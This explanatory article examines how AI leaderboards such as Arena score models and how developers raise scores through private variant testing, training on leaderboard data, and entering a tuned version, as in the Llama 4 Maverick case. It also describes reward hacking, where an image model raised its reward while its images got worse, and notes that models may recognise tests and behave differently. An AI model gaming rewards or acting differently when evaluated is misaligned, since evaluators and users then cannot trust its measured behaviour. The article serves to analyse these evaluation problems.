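# Optimising AI models against third-party evaluations: how scores are gamed and what evaluators can certify

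## What do third-party evaluators measure, and what do they sell?

Third-party evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) is the testing or ranking of AI models by organisations that did not develop them. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce new text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, known as labs, train them and use them to build chatbots and coding assistants. Labs also test their own models, but they have a stake in the results, so buyers, journalists and governments look to outside evaluators as well. These evaluators test different things, and some sell their results, with samples of the human judgements behind them, to the labs whose models they rank. A lab can then use this data to improve its next model, which the same evaluator may go on to rank.

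### Who the evaluators are

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, runs a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It uses the votes to compute a leaderboard. As The Next Web (2026) explained in January, the ranking measures whether people prefer an answer, not whether it is correct. Visitors use the site for free and vote without pay. Arena makes its money by selling labs and other businesses detailed analysis of how models fare with its voters.

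Scale AI, Surge and Mercor sell human judgement too, but they pay the people who supply it. According to *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, by the investment-research firm Sacra, Scale built a managed workforce paid per labelling task, while Mercor charges labs $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates who grade model outputs. The lab orders the work and receives the graded answers, typically as training material. Arena charges labs by the volume of comparisons, votes and prompts they use. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says in The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as the human-data firms. Mercor's annualised revenue passed $1 billion earlier in 2026, about ten times what Arena reported that June.

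Non-profit evaluators focus more on how dangerous a model is than on how appealing it is. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) became known for measuring how long a task a model can finish unaided, and Apollo Research for looking for signs that a model deceives the people it works for. A CNBC report of October 2026, which Formosa Deportiva carries as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), describes such groups as mainly assessing what models can do, what risks they pose and when they behave badly. They give their findings to the lab and often to the public. Most are non-profits that rely on donors. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in the autumn of 2026 to take outside evaluators into their companies, but nobody had yet settled who would fund the evaluators or how much they would be allowed to see.

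Governments have their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), funded by British taxpayers, tests how much advanced models could help hackers or makers of biological weapons, and how easily users can get round the models' safeguards. It reports to ministers and to the developer, and publishes some of its findings.

### Terms

Labs train a language model in two broad stages. They first train it to predict text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but does not make it an assistant. The second stage, post-training, shapes how the model behaves, such as whether it follows instructions, what it refuses, and how long and warm its answers are. The data used in post-training includes people's judgements of which of two answers is better, which is why votes on a website are worth money.

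Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity is what it tends to do in use. A coding assistant with access to a user's files is capable of deleting them. Its propensity is how often it deletes files that nobody asked it to touch. One success is enough to establish a capability, but measuring a propensity means estimating a frequency, so an evaluator has to watch many runs in situations that resemble real use. Even then, the evaluator can miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful once in a thousand runs, a test of a hundred runs will miss it about nine times in ten.

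Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, makes propensity even harder to measure because the model may behave differently elsewhere. In its October 2026 funding announcement, Arena argued that fixed benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) stop working once a model detects the test, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍*. Arena sells an alternative to fixed benchmarks, so this argument is partly advertising, but safety evaluators with nothing to sell share the concern.

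Scores, audits and certifications are different things. A score is a number produced by a set procedure, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly. In an audit, an outside body examines evidence against stated criteria, often with access that the public lacks, and reports what it finds. Certification goes further, because an outside body states, for others to rely on, that a model or developer meets a stated requirement. Public discussion tends to blur these distinctions. For example, the voluntary accord that President Trump presented in late September 2026 encouraged AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as if the two were interchangeable. A place on Arena's leaderboard is a score, and Arena does not certify by it that the model meets any requirement.

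### How a vote becomes a score

Arena ranks models by blind pairwise votes, a procedure its creators describe in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). A visitor types any question or request, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor can continue the conversation before picking the better answer, declaring a tie or marking both as bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes that people cast when they already know the names do not count towards the ranking. The creators also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model's name or maker. They chose comparisons over marks out of ten because they saw no way to hold so many strangers to one marking scheme.

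To get from votes to a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength score per model. It assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the gap between their scores. On the usual 400-point scale, which comes from chess ratings, with R for each model's score, the formula is:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

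Equal scores give A an even chance of winning. If A leads by 50 points, the exponent is −50/400, or −0.125. Ten to that power is about 0.75, and 1 divided by 1.75 is about 0.57, so A should win about 57% of the votes between the two. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

In December 2023 Arena reported a score of 1201 for the March version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1152 for the June version. By the rating formula, a gap of 49 points means the June version would still win about 43 of every 100 votes against the March version. Users had been arguing for months about whether GPT-4 had got worse, and the scores seemed to show that it had, but a gap that looks large on a leaderboard can be hard to notice in any single conversation.

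A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood estimation. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Until December 2023 the site used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game and so gives recent games more weight. That makes sense for people because they improve, but most models do not change after release, so Arena moved to Bradley–Terry, which ignores the order of the votes. Arena conceded that the assumption of unchanging models is weaker for those that labs run on their own computers, since a lab can alter such a model without notice.

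The site also shows pairs of models with similar strength more often, where the outcome is least certain. Chiang and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to votes on pairs it rarely shows.

Arena publishes a margin of error, or confidence interval, around each score, and since November 2025 it has also published a "rank spread". As Arena describes it, the spread runs from the best to the worst place a model could hold, given all the models' intervals. For example, if three models had intervals of 1495 to 1505, 1486 to 1498, and 1465 to 1475, the first two intervals would overlap, so either of those models could be first or second, and Arena would treat them as tied. The third model could only be third. Headlines often announce a new number one when its interval still overlaps with the second-placed model's.

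The score is also purely relative. Adding 100 points to every model's score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a high rank shows that voters preferred a model to its rivals, but not whether they thought it was good. Votes for "both are bad" give some evidence of whether they did. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that drew many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. As far as network addresses can identify individual voters, the same voters grew harsher over time.

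Meanwhile, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. People had become harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. That is a good reason to rank models by comparison, but it also means the ranking would look much the same however satisfied voters were with the models.

### Arena as a business

Arena began in spring 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, under LMSYS, a collaboration among several universities. It published its first leaderboard after about a week, based on 4,700 votes. Donations and grants funded it, including some from Google's data-science site Kaggle and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reported in *Yapay zekâ testlerinin kalbi şirketleşiyor*. In April 2025 the founders made it a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which raised $100 million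 a month later. *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (PYMNTS, 2025), citing Bloomberg, put the company's valuation at $600 million.

The company launched its first paid product, AI Evaluations, on 16 September 2025. In January 2026 it announced another $150 million of investment at a valuation of $1.7 billion. The press release said its annualised run rate had passed $30 million by December (LMArena, 2026). It shortened its name to Arena later that month. At the end of June, Angelopoulos announced a run rate above $100 million in *$100M in eight months*. In October investors added $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (UA.News, *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*).

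An annualised run rate scales recent income up to a full year, so $100 million corresponds to a little over $8 million a month. Arena has described the figure as ARR, which investors normally use to mean annual recurring revenue, the income from subscriptions. But according to The Next Web, Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that customers pay for what they consume. A lab testing several versions of a model before a launch may buy many votes one month and hardly any the next.

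LMArena says that a buyer of its AI Evaluations product gets in-depth evaluations based on feedback from the site's visitors, representative samples of that feedback for checking the analysis, and a service agreement with delivery deadlines. Unlike an ordinary test report, the product includes some of the judgements behind the marks.

LMArena made four commitments at the launch. It promised to evaluate all models, including unreleased ones, by the same method and without preferential treatment. It would always devote a "sizable portion" of its sampling to publicly available and open-source models. It would keep key datasets and foundational research public. It would also use flexible pricing to support non-profit institutions and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The public leaderboard would remain free to read.

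Most of these promises, including the one about "a sizable portion", come without numbers, so it is hard for an outsider to tell when one has been broken. Openness is the easiest to check. LMArena has published some of the votes and the code that computes its leaderboards. One public dataset has "140k" in its name, while the company counted more than two million votes a month when it launched AI Evaluations. Scoring every lab by the same method does not guarantee neutrality, because some labs may arrive better prepared. Labs can test unreleased models on the site under codenames, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) and LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disagree about whether this favours the largest labs.

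Arena tells its users that it may also share their conversations, with identifying details removed, in private evaluations with companies working to improve their models. In a January 2026 press release, LMArena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the customers that use its evaluations to improve their models.

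## How does comparative preference data reach post-training?

Each vote on Arena produces a record of a prompt, two outputs and the voter's choice. A developer can train a model on these records directly, or train a reward model on them first. A reward model predicts which output people would prefer, and its predictions guide the training of the main model. Leaderboard scores can also shape a model without anyone training on the votes, because a developer may use the scores to decide which weakness to work on or which of several versions under test to release.

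### Training a reward model

Post-training can involve millions of outputs, far too many for people to judge. The reward model stands in for the people. It takes a prompt and one output and returns a number, r, which should be higher for outputs that people like more. To train it, developers take the two outputs from each recorded vote and adjust the model to reduce this loss, a measure of its error:

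$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any difference in reward into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model used for leaderboards, on a different scale and with scores assigned to single outputs instead of models.

Suppose a voter preferred answer A to answer B, and the reward model gives A 1.2 and B 0.4. It then gives the voter's choice a probability of σ(1.2 − 0.4), or about 69%, and the loss is −log(0.69), or about 0.37. With the rewards swapped, the probability would be 31% and the loss 1.17. The size of the correction depends on how much probability the reward model gave to the wrong outcome, so the scores would move more than twice as strongly in the second case. The formula doesn't include the voter's reasons, so the reward model picks up whatever features tend to go with winning.

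Developers then use the reward model to train the main model with reinforcement learning. The main model produces several outputs for the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely and the others less likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because the reward model's scores are only reliable for outputs similar to the ones people voted on.

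Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, describe a recent industrial version of this method. They fine-tuned vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, to serve as reward models for the image generator Qwen-Image-2.0. These reward models reason in words and then score each image separately. For images made from text, the scores cover how well the image fits the request, how attractive it is and how faithful its portraits are. For edited images, they cover how accurately the generator followed the instruction. A lab can train such reward models on judgements from its own paid workers, so it does not need a public leaderboard.

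### Training on the votes directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. It treats the change in an output's probability during training as the reward. The loss for one vote is:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{preferred})}{\pi_0(\text{preferred})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_0(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

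In this formula, π is the probability that the model in training gives to an output, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β sets how strongly the votes count. The loss falls as the preferred output becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one, with β at 0.1, the term in brackets is about 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63.

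DPO takes less compute than reinforcement learning with a reward model, but it learns only from outputs that people have already compared. It also treats every vote alike, whether the winner was slightly or vastly better. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Arena as Offline Reward*, try to fix this second problem with a method called ArenaPO. They computed their own model ratings from two collections of image comparisons, Pick-a-Pic v2 and HPD v3, which record the model behind each image. Despite the method's name, the ratings do not come from the company Arena's leaderboard.

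ArenaPO first treats each comparison as a game between the two models that made the images. From all the games it estimates the average quality of each model's images, with an uncertainty around it. It then estimates how much better the winning image in each pair was. If d is the winning model's average minus the loser's, and s combines their two uncertainties, the expected gap is:

$$\text{gap} = d + s\,\frac{\phi(d/s)}{\Phi(d/s)}$$

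Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The second term corrects for the observed win. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an image from HunyuanDiT (average 23.41) beat one from Stable Diffusion XL (average 21.55). The estimated gap was 1.97, slightly more than the 1.86 difference between the averages. When a model with an average of 22.97 beat one with 26.59, the estimated gap was only 0.32. ArenaPO uses the estimated gap as a margin in the DPO loss, so training pushes the winner further ahead of the loser when the gap is large.

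The estimate depends only on which models made the images, not on the images themselves. If a weak model produces a far better image than a strong one, ArenaPO still records a narrow win.

Li and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with ArenaPO beat the original version 79% of the time, averaged across five automatic measures, with no new human votes. One of the five, PickScore, is a reward model from the Pick-a-Pic project, so it is a weak check on a model trained on Pick-a-Pic. Most of the improvement over ordinary DPO seems to come from having any margin at all. On ImageReward, another of the five, ordinary DPO scored 0.17, DPO with the same fixed margin for every pair scored 0.65, and ArenaPO scored 0.69.

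In principle, the same method could use Arena's published votes, because they include both models' names. Li and colleagues did not try this.

### Scores as a guide for developers

A developer can learn little about what to fix from a single leaderboard score, but more from scores by category. Arena divided its text-to-image ranking into categories after analysing more than four million user prompts, which ranged from fantasy art to logos and posters. A developer whose model does well on fantasy art but badly on posters can collect more examples of posters and train on those, so the votes can influence what the model learns even if none of them enter the training data.

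Developers follow these scores. *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the new model scored 79 points above its predecessor overall and 91 points above it in text rendering, the drawing of legible words inside an image. Microsoft may have seen a weakness in text rendering and gathered data to correct it, but the announcement shows only that the company tracks the category.

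Labs can also use scores more simply, to choose between variants. They usually train several versions of a model and can have Arena's visitors compare them before launch. If a lab releases the highest-scoring version, the voters have influenced the product even though nobody trained on their votes. Over many releases, this selection works like slow training, especially if each new model starts from the last winner.

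### Arena's experiment with its own votes

Arena has published an unusually detailed account of how votes can raise a model's place in a ranking. On 2 October 2026, it announced that it had used five million of its votes to improve two publicly downloadable image generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. All six authors, including Angelopoulos, list Arena as an affiliation.

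FLUX.2-dev rose from 1132.8 to 1202.1 on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard, with margins of error of 14 and 13 points. Under the rating formula, a 69-point lead means voters would pick the new version over the old one about 60% of the time. Ideogram 4 rose from 1204 to 1223.5, which put it ahead of every open model on the leaderboard. Voters would be expected to pick its new version over the old one only about 53% of the time.

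In its announcement, Arena also ranked FLUX.2-dev "#2 on the live T2I [text-to-image] leaderboard", which does not fit the figures in the paper. On the leaderboard of 4 September, three other models were clearly ahead of it, at 1232, 1258 and 1261. In June, Arena (2026) had placed a model with 1204 points ninth. Arena may have meant second among open models, behind the original Ideogram 4, but did not say so in the announcement.

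Ban and colleagues built the reward model by training Qwen3.6-27B, an open vision-language model, with the pairwise loss described above. The votes dated from April 2025 to June 2026 and covered more than 100 image generators, and the team removed careless voters and poor prompts before training. Arena's leaderboard included 5.4 million text-to-image votes by early June, so the reward model was trained on about as many votes as the ranking was based on.

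The team then took 10,000 prompts from Arena's users. At each step of reinforcement learning, FLUX.2-dev produced 24 images for each of 48 prompts, and the reward model scored them. When the team trained with this reward alone, the reward kept rising, but the images soon stopped improving and then got worse. They became more decorative and increasingly left out things the prompt asked for. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, preferred the best trained version of FLUX.2-dev to the original in only 51% of comparisons. For Ideogram 4 the figure was 27%, so training had made that model much worse. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing better at what the reward is supposed to measure.

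Ban and colleagues added checklists, or rubrics, to make the reward harder to game. A Gemini model wrote about 18 yes-or-no questions for each prompt, such as whether a logo was round or showed the right name. The reward for faithfulness was the share of questions to which another AI model answered yes. A second checklist penalised unrequested additions, but only for strict prompts, which left little room for invention. An Impressionist picture of a country road may reasonably include extra flowers, but a spaceship "with no background" should have no scenery. About three in ten prompts were strict. On a sample of 400 prompts, the automatic sorting into strict and other prompts agreed with two of the authors about 90% of the time, but nobody checked the faithfulness questions by hand.

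The team next went through 205 failures of the improved model and found two recurring faults. The model put garbled text into pictures, and it drifted towards photographs when the prompt asked for another style. The team built a detector for each fault and combined the rewards as follows:

$$R = p' + f + g\,c$$

Here p, f and c are the preference, faithfulness and constraint rewards, each measured in standard deviations from the current batch's average. The value of g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for the rest. If a detector finds a fault and p is positive, p′ is zero; otherwise, p′ equals p. For a non-strict prompt, an image with a preference reward of 1.5 and a faithfulness reward of −0.5 has a total of 1.0. If a detector finds garbled text in the image, the preference reward becomes zero and the total falls to −0.5.

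The model gets no reward for passing a detector. When the team rewarded passing instead, the win rate under the Gemini judge fell from 63% to 53%.

Finally, the team averaged the weights of two versions of FLUX.2-dev, one trained with the detectors and one without. The table shows how often two AI judges preferred each version to the original model. Versions marked "Arena" were trained with the reward model built on Arena's votes, and the others with PickScore, which anyone can download.

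| Reward used in training | Arena, Gemini judge | PickScore, Gemini judge | Arena, GPT-5.4 judge | PickScore, GPT-5.4 judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| With the constraint checklist | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |
| With the detectors as well | 63.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| Average of the last two versions | 66.0% | 62.6% | 57.2% | 62.3% |

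The checklists clearly helped, but it is less clear that Arena's five million votes helped more than the free alternative, PickScore. The version trained on Arena's votes did better under the Gemini judge, but the margins of error overlap. The PickScore version did better under the GPT-5.4 judge by five percentage points, and those margins do not overlap. Ban and colleagues give no live leaderboard score for the PickScore version, so the two versions cannot be compared using the votes of Arena's own users.

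More votes seemed to help, with diminishing returns. With a reward model based on about 10,000 votes, the version with the constraint checklist won 53.7% of comparisons under the Gemini judge. It won 60.7% with 100,000 votes, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. The team trained with only one random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The detectors also cover only the faults the team noticed. *Strong Reward Only*, another paper on image generators, found experimentally that combining several rewards does not in itself prevent reward hacking. The result depends heavily on how reliable each reward is.

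The team tested two versions of FLUX.2-dev with Arena's voters. The version with the constraint checklist scored 1190.3 and the averaged version scored 1202.1. In the abstract, the team reports only the larger gain. The 12-point difference between the versions is smaller than the margin of error on the higher score alone.

### The same voters on both sides

Arena's users wrote the prompts, cast the votes that trained the reward model, and then judged the resulting model. The training data ended in June, before the final votes, so the model had not memorised the answers. But a model trained to please Arena's voters should rise in Arena's rankings whether or not other people like its images more.

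Ban and colleagues tested the final version of FLUX.2-dev on 791 prompts from a public test set that they had not used in training or in choosing between versions. It won 60% of comparisons with the original model. This is good evidence that the gain extends beyond Arena's prompts, but little evidence about other people's tastes, because a Gemini model judged the comparisons. That judge is also less independent than it might seem, since Gemini models wrote the checklists used in training.

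A stronger test would be to enter the new version on another platform with its own voters. The original FLUX.2-dev is already on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, where it has been only 11 points below the high-quality version of Ideogram 4, compared with about 71 points on Arena. The two platforms may differ in their scales, prompts and settings, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, a 69-point gain on Arena might not be as large elsewhere. The paper reports no results from Artificial Analysis.

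### What Arena shares with developers

Arena's researchers could draw on the company's whole archive of votes. Outside developers get less, and how much less is not public. LMArena says labs use its feedback "to build more reliable models", but its launch announcement for AI Evaluations does not specify the size of the feedback samples or whether a customer may train on them.

Arena has not published its contracts or how much data its customers receive. Its notice to users about sharing conversations allows it to give labs more than scores, but does not show that it sells raw votes as training data.

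If customers may train on the samples, sample size would matter a great deal. In Arena's experiment with image votes, increasing a reward model's training data from 10,000 votes to 100,000 produced most of the improvement gained by using the full set. A sample of 100,000 votes could be valuable to a lab, while a few hundred would be useful mainly for spotting mistakes. The image results may not apply to chat, for which *The Leaderboard Illusion* includes a separate fine-tuning experiment with Arena data.

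A lab can also learn from Arena without buying anything. When a lab runs a model on its own computers, Arena has to send it the visitors' prompts to that model, so the lab sees examples of what Arena's users ask, though not their votes. It could write or commission good answers to similar prompts and train on those, subject to any agreement with Arena about using the prompts.

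## How can a model rise on a leaderboard without getting better?

A leaderboard score comes from a limited number of votes, so it always contains some luck. A developer that tests many variants and releases the top scorer will tend to pick one whose score is too high by chance, even if every voter was honest. Developers can also tune a model to the kind of prompts a leaderboard's users write, or enter a different version from the one they release. Outsiders can try to push a model up by voting dishonestly or by choosing prompts that suit it.

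### Picking the luckiest score

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, meaning that it typically misses the true value by about that much. The chance that one variant's error stays below x standard errors is Φ(x), the area under the bell curve to the left of x. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 27 stay below x is:

$$P(\text{largest error} < x) = \Phi(x)^{27}$$

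This chance reaches one half when Φ(x) is about 0.975, at x ≈ 1.95. The top score is therefore as likely as not to be at least 19.5 points too high. The average is slightly above this midpoint, because the largest error is occasionally very large:

$$E[\text{largest error}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 27\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{26}\,dx \approx 2.0$$

Two standard errors equal 20 points. Under the rating formula, a model that was actually 20 points better than the other variants would win about 53% of votes against them, whereas this one would win half.

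The bias grows slowly with the number of variants. With the same standard error, choosing from two variants adds about 6 points, from ten about 15, and from fifty about 22. More votes reduce the bias by lowering the standard error. Against evenly matched opponents whose own scores are well established, a score from n votes has a standard error of roughly 347/√n points, which is about 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6 after 3,000.

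A fresh test after release removes the bias if the score uses only the new votes and the developer releases the same model it tested. The errors in the new votes are independent of the luck that got the variant chosen, so they average out to zero. Adding new votes to the old ones only reduces the bias. If the original 20 points of bias came from 1,200 votes, another 1,200 would leave about 10 points, and another 12,000 would leave about 2.

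Real variants are rarely equally good, so the top scorer is usually better as well as luckier than the others, at least by these voters' standards. The part of the gain that comes from being better will also appear in fresh votes.

### Private testing on Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues investigated how much this matters on Arena. They combined data from several sources, covering about two million comparisons, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and they started the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely.

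Arena leaves private models out of the data it publishes. To find them, the team collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, all shortly before the release of its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Another 16 Meta variants were on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images. The team found none from universities. Models sometimes misstate who made them, so these counts are approximate.

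The team could not see the private variants' scores, so they ran a small experiment. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance can explain the 17-point gap. But a developer allowed to keep only the better score would have gained four places.

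They also entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. The gap is about twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference in what voters liked. Cohere's internal tests had not shown which version was better, and in such a case a company can easily end up shipping whichever one scores higher on the leaderboard.

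Singh and colleagues also simulated testing more variants, but their figures are inconsistent. A summary of their findings gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty.

### Training on the leaderboard's own prompts

Testing private variants also gives developers more of the prompts that Arena's users write. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of all Arena data, OpenAI's received 20.4%, and 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. They based this on each developer's share of the comparisons, so it measures how much data developers could have collected rather than how much they trained on.

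Old prompts help predict new ones because users repeat themselves. In about 197,000 single-turn conversations that Arena sent to Cohere, removing duplicates within each month cut the number of prompts by a fifth on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To see how much such data helps, the team fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere base model with seven billion parameters. All three had the same amount of training, but Arena data made up 0%, 30% and 70% of their respective training mixes. The team then tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts written by Arena users, with GPT-4o judging their answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested the copies outside Arena on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

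| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The "112%" gain in the paper's abstract is the relative increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. The win rate rose by 26 percentage points, which left the model level with a fairly modest rival.

The experiment shows that data from a leaderboard's users can greatly raise results on that leaderboard's prompts while another well-known score stays about the same. Singh and colleagues read the MMLU scores as a sign that the models had overfitted, meaning that they had learned to do well on one test without gaining a general skill. The experiment does not quite show this, because MMLU tests knowledge through multiple-choice questions, and a model could become much better at answering open requests without improving on it. A fairer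 check would have used open requests from people who do not use Arena.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4, as reproduced by Willison, reported a score of 1417 on Arena for "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. That score put Maverick above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers soon noticed that the version on Arena was not the one Meta had released for download.

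Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that by 12 April the downloadable version ranked 32nd, but cautioned that small differences in score separated many of the models.

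Luck in choosing among variants is unlikely to explain such a large fall. Meta had tuned one model for voters and released another, so users could have learned little about the second from even a perfectly accurate score for the first. Meta used the word "experimental" in its announcement, but a reader who saw only the leaderboard could easily have mistaken the score for that of the released Maverick.

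The experimental version may also have been the highest-scoring of the 27 variants that Singh and colleagues found, but they did not have the other variants' scores, so they could not tell how much Meta gained by choosing among them.

### Arena's reply to the study

LMArena, as Arena was then called, accepted some of the study's recommendations but disputed most of its claims. It objected most firmly to the 100-point gain. It calculated that a developer that tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

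In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena added that the simulation mixed up luck with real differences between variants. The gain from real differences depends on how far apart the variants are, and the researchers had assumed a spread. Arena also saw nothing wrong with such gains, since helping developers find their best model is one purpose of a benchmark.

Arena is right about the size of the bias. With 50 equal variants and 3,000 votes each, the arithmetic at the start of this section gives about 14 points, close to Arena's 11. Luck alone could produce a 100-point gain only if Arena collected far fewer votes. But the smaller bias is real, and it is greatest on launch day, when a company announces its model's rank. By its own account, Arena used to publish a score once a model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. A new model could therefore enter the leaderboard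 with a score based entirely on the votes that had led the company to choose it.

LMArena replied that the scores of the two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B had overlapping margins of error. That is true, so the experiment revealed no fault in how Arena computes scores. The reply doesn't answer the complaint that a developer may keep the higher of two such scores and discard the other.

LMArena also denied favouring large labs. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the platform had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues counted only four for Cohere, but LMArena's figure includes models that read images. The evidence of deliberate favouritism is therefore weak. Large labs still gain more from the same rule because they have more variants to enter, as LMArena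 acknowledged when explaining why they submit more models.

The charge of an "unstated policy" is partly justified. LMArena pointed out that it had published rules in March 2024 for testing unreleased models. But in the same reply it promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants, so the earlier rules evidently had not made this clear.

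LMArena and the paper barely disagree about how much data open models received. LMArena disputed a figure of 8.8% and gave its own as 40.9%, but the lower figure covers only fully open-source models, for which the paper gives 8.9%. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models, whose makers don't release everything used to build them, brings the total to 38.6%. Even so, two companies received about as much data as all the open models together.

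LMArena also defended its practice of showing the best models more often to give users a better experience. That is a reasonable aim for a website, but the practice gives more data to the companies that already lead.

LMArena's last objection was that the 112% gain came from ArenaHard, a fixed test with an AI judge, and not from the live leaderboard. This is correct, so the figure doesn't predict gains in Arena scores. But ArenaHard consists of Arena users' prompts, and Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between its results and Arena's rankings. In a later experiment by Arena itself, training with its votes raised an image model by 69 points, which makes it harder to dispute that training on Arena data can raise a model's Arena score.

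Arena's leaders do not regard this kind of optimisation as cheating. In a response quoted by The Decoder, they argued that if testing and data help developers satisfy millions of people, "that's a positive thing". Whether it is positive depends on what the voters reward.

### How Arena changed its rules

Arena first dealt with models that disappeared from the site. Singh and colleagues had found that Arena listed 47 models as retired but had almost stopped showing another 205 without announcing it. Withdrawing models can distort the ranking of those that remain, because the Bradley–Terry model treats old and new votes as results of the same contest even though the prompts have changed. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A model that was good at Russian but left early would keep a score based mostly on English prompts.

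The team showed the effect with four simulated models and two kinds of task. When one model was removed before the mix of tasks changed, the four models ranked in a different order. In June 2025 Arena began keeping a public list of retired models, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*.

That document also included a promise to publish, from July 2025, all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that others could reproduce it. But LMArena (2025) offered only "a fraction of the data" in the policy it issued in September and in the versions since.

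In its reply to the study, LMArena promised to label a new model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. On 18 September 2025, it introduced a "preliminary" label for any model that had an anonymous test before release. The new rule covers more models, but the label stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes. LMArena doesn't say how many that is, so outsiders can't check when it should remove the label.

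Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addressed the Maverick problem more directly. A developer may now have a model ranked up to two weeks before general release, but must confirm in writing that the ranked and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Developers must also keep a ranked model available for at least 30 days.

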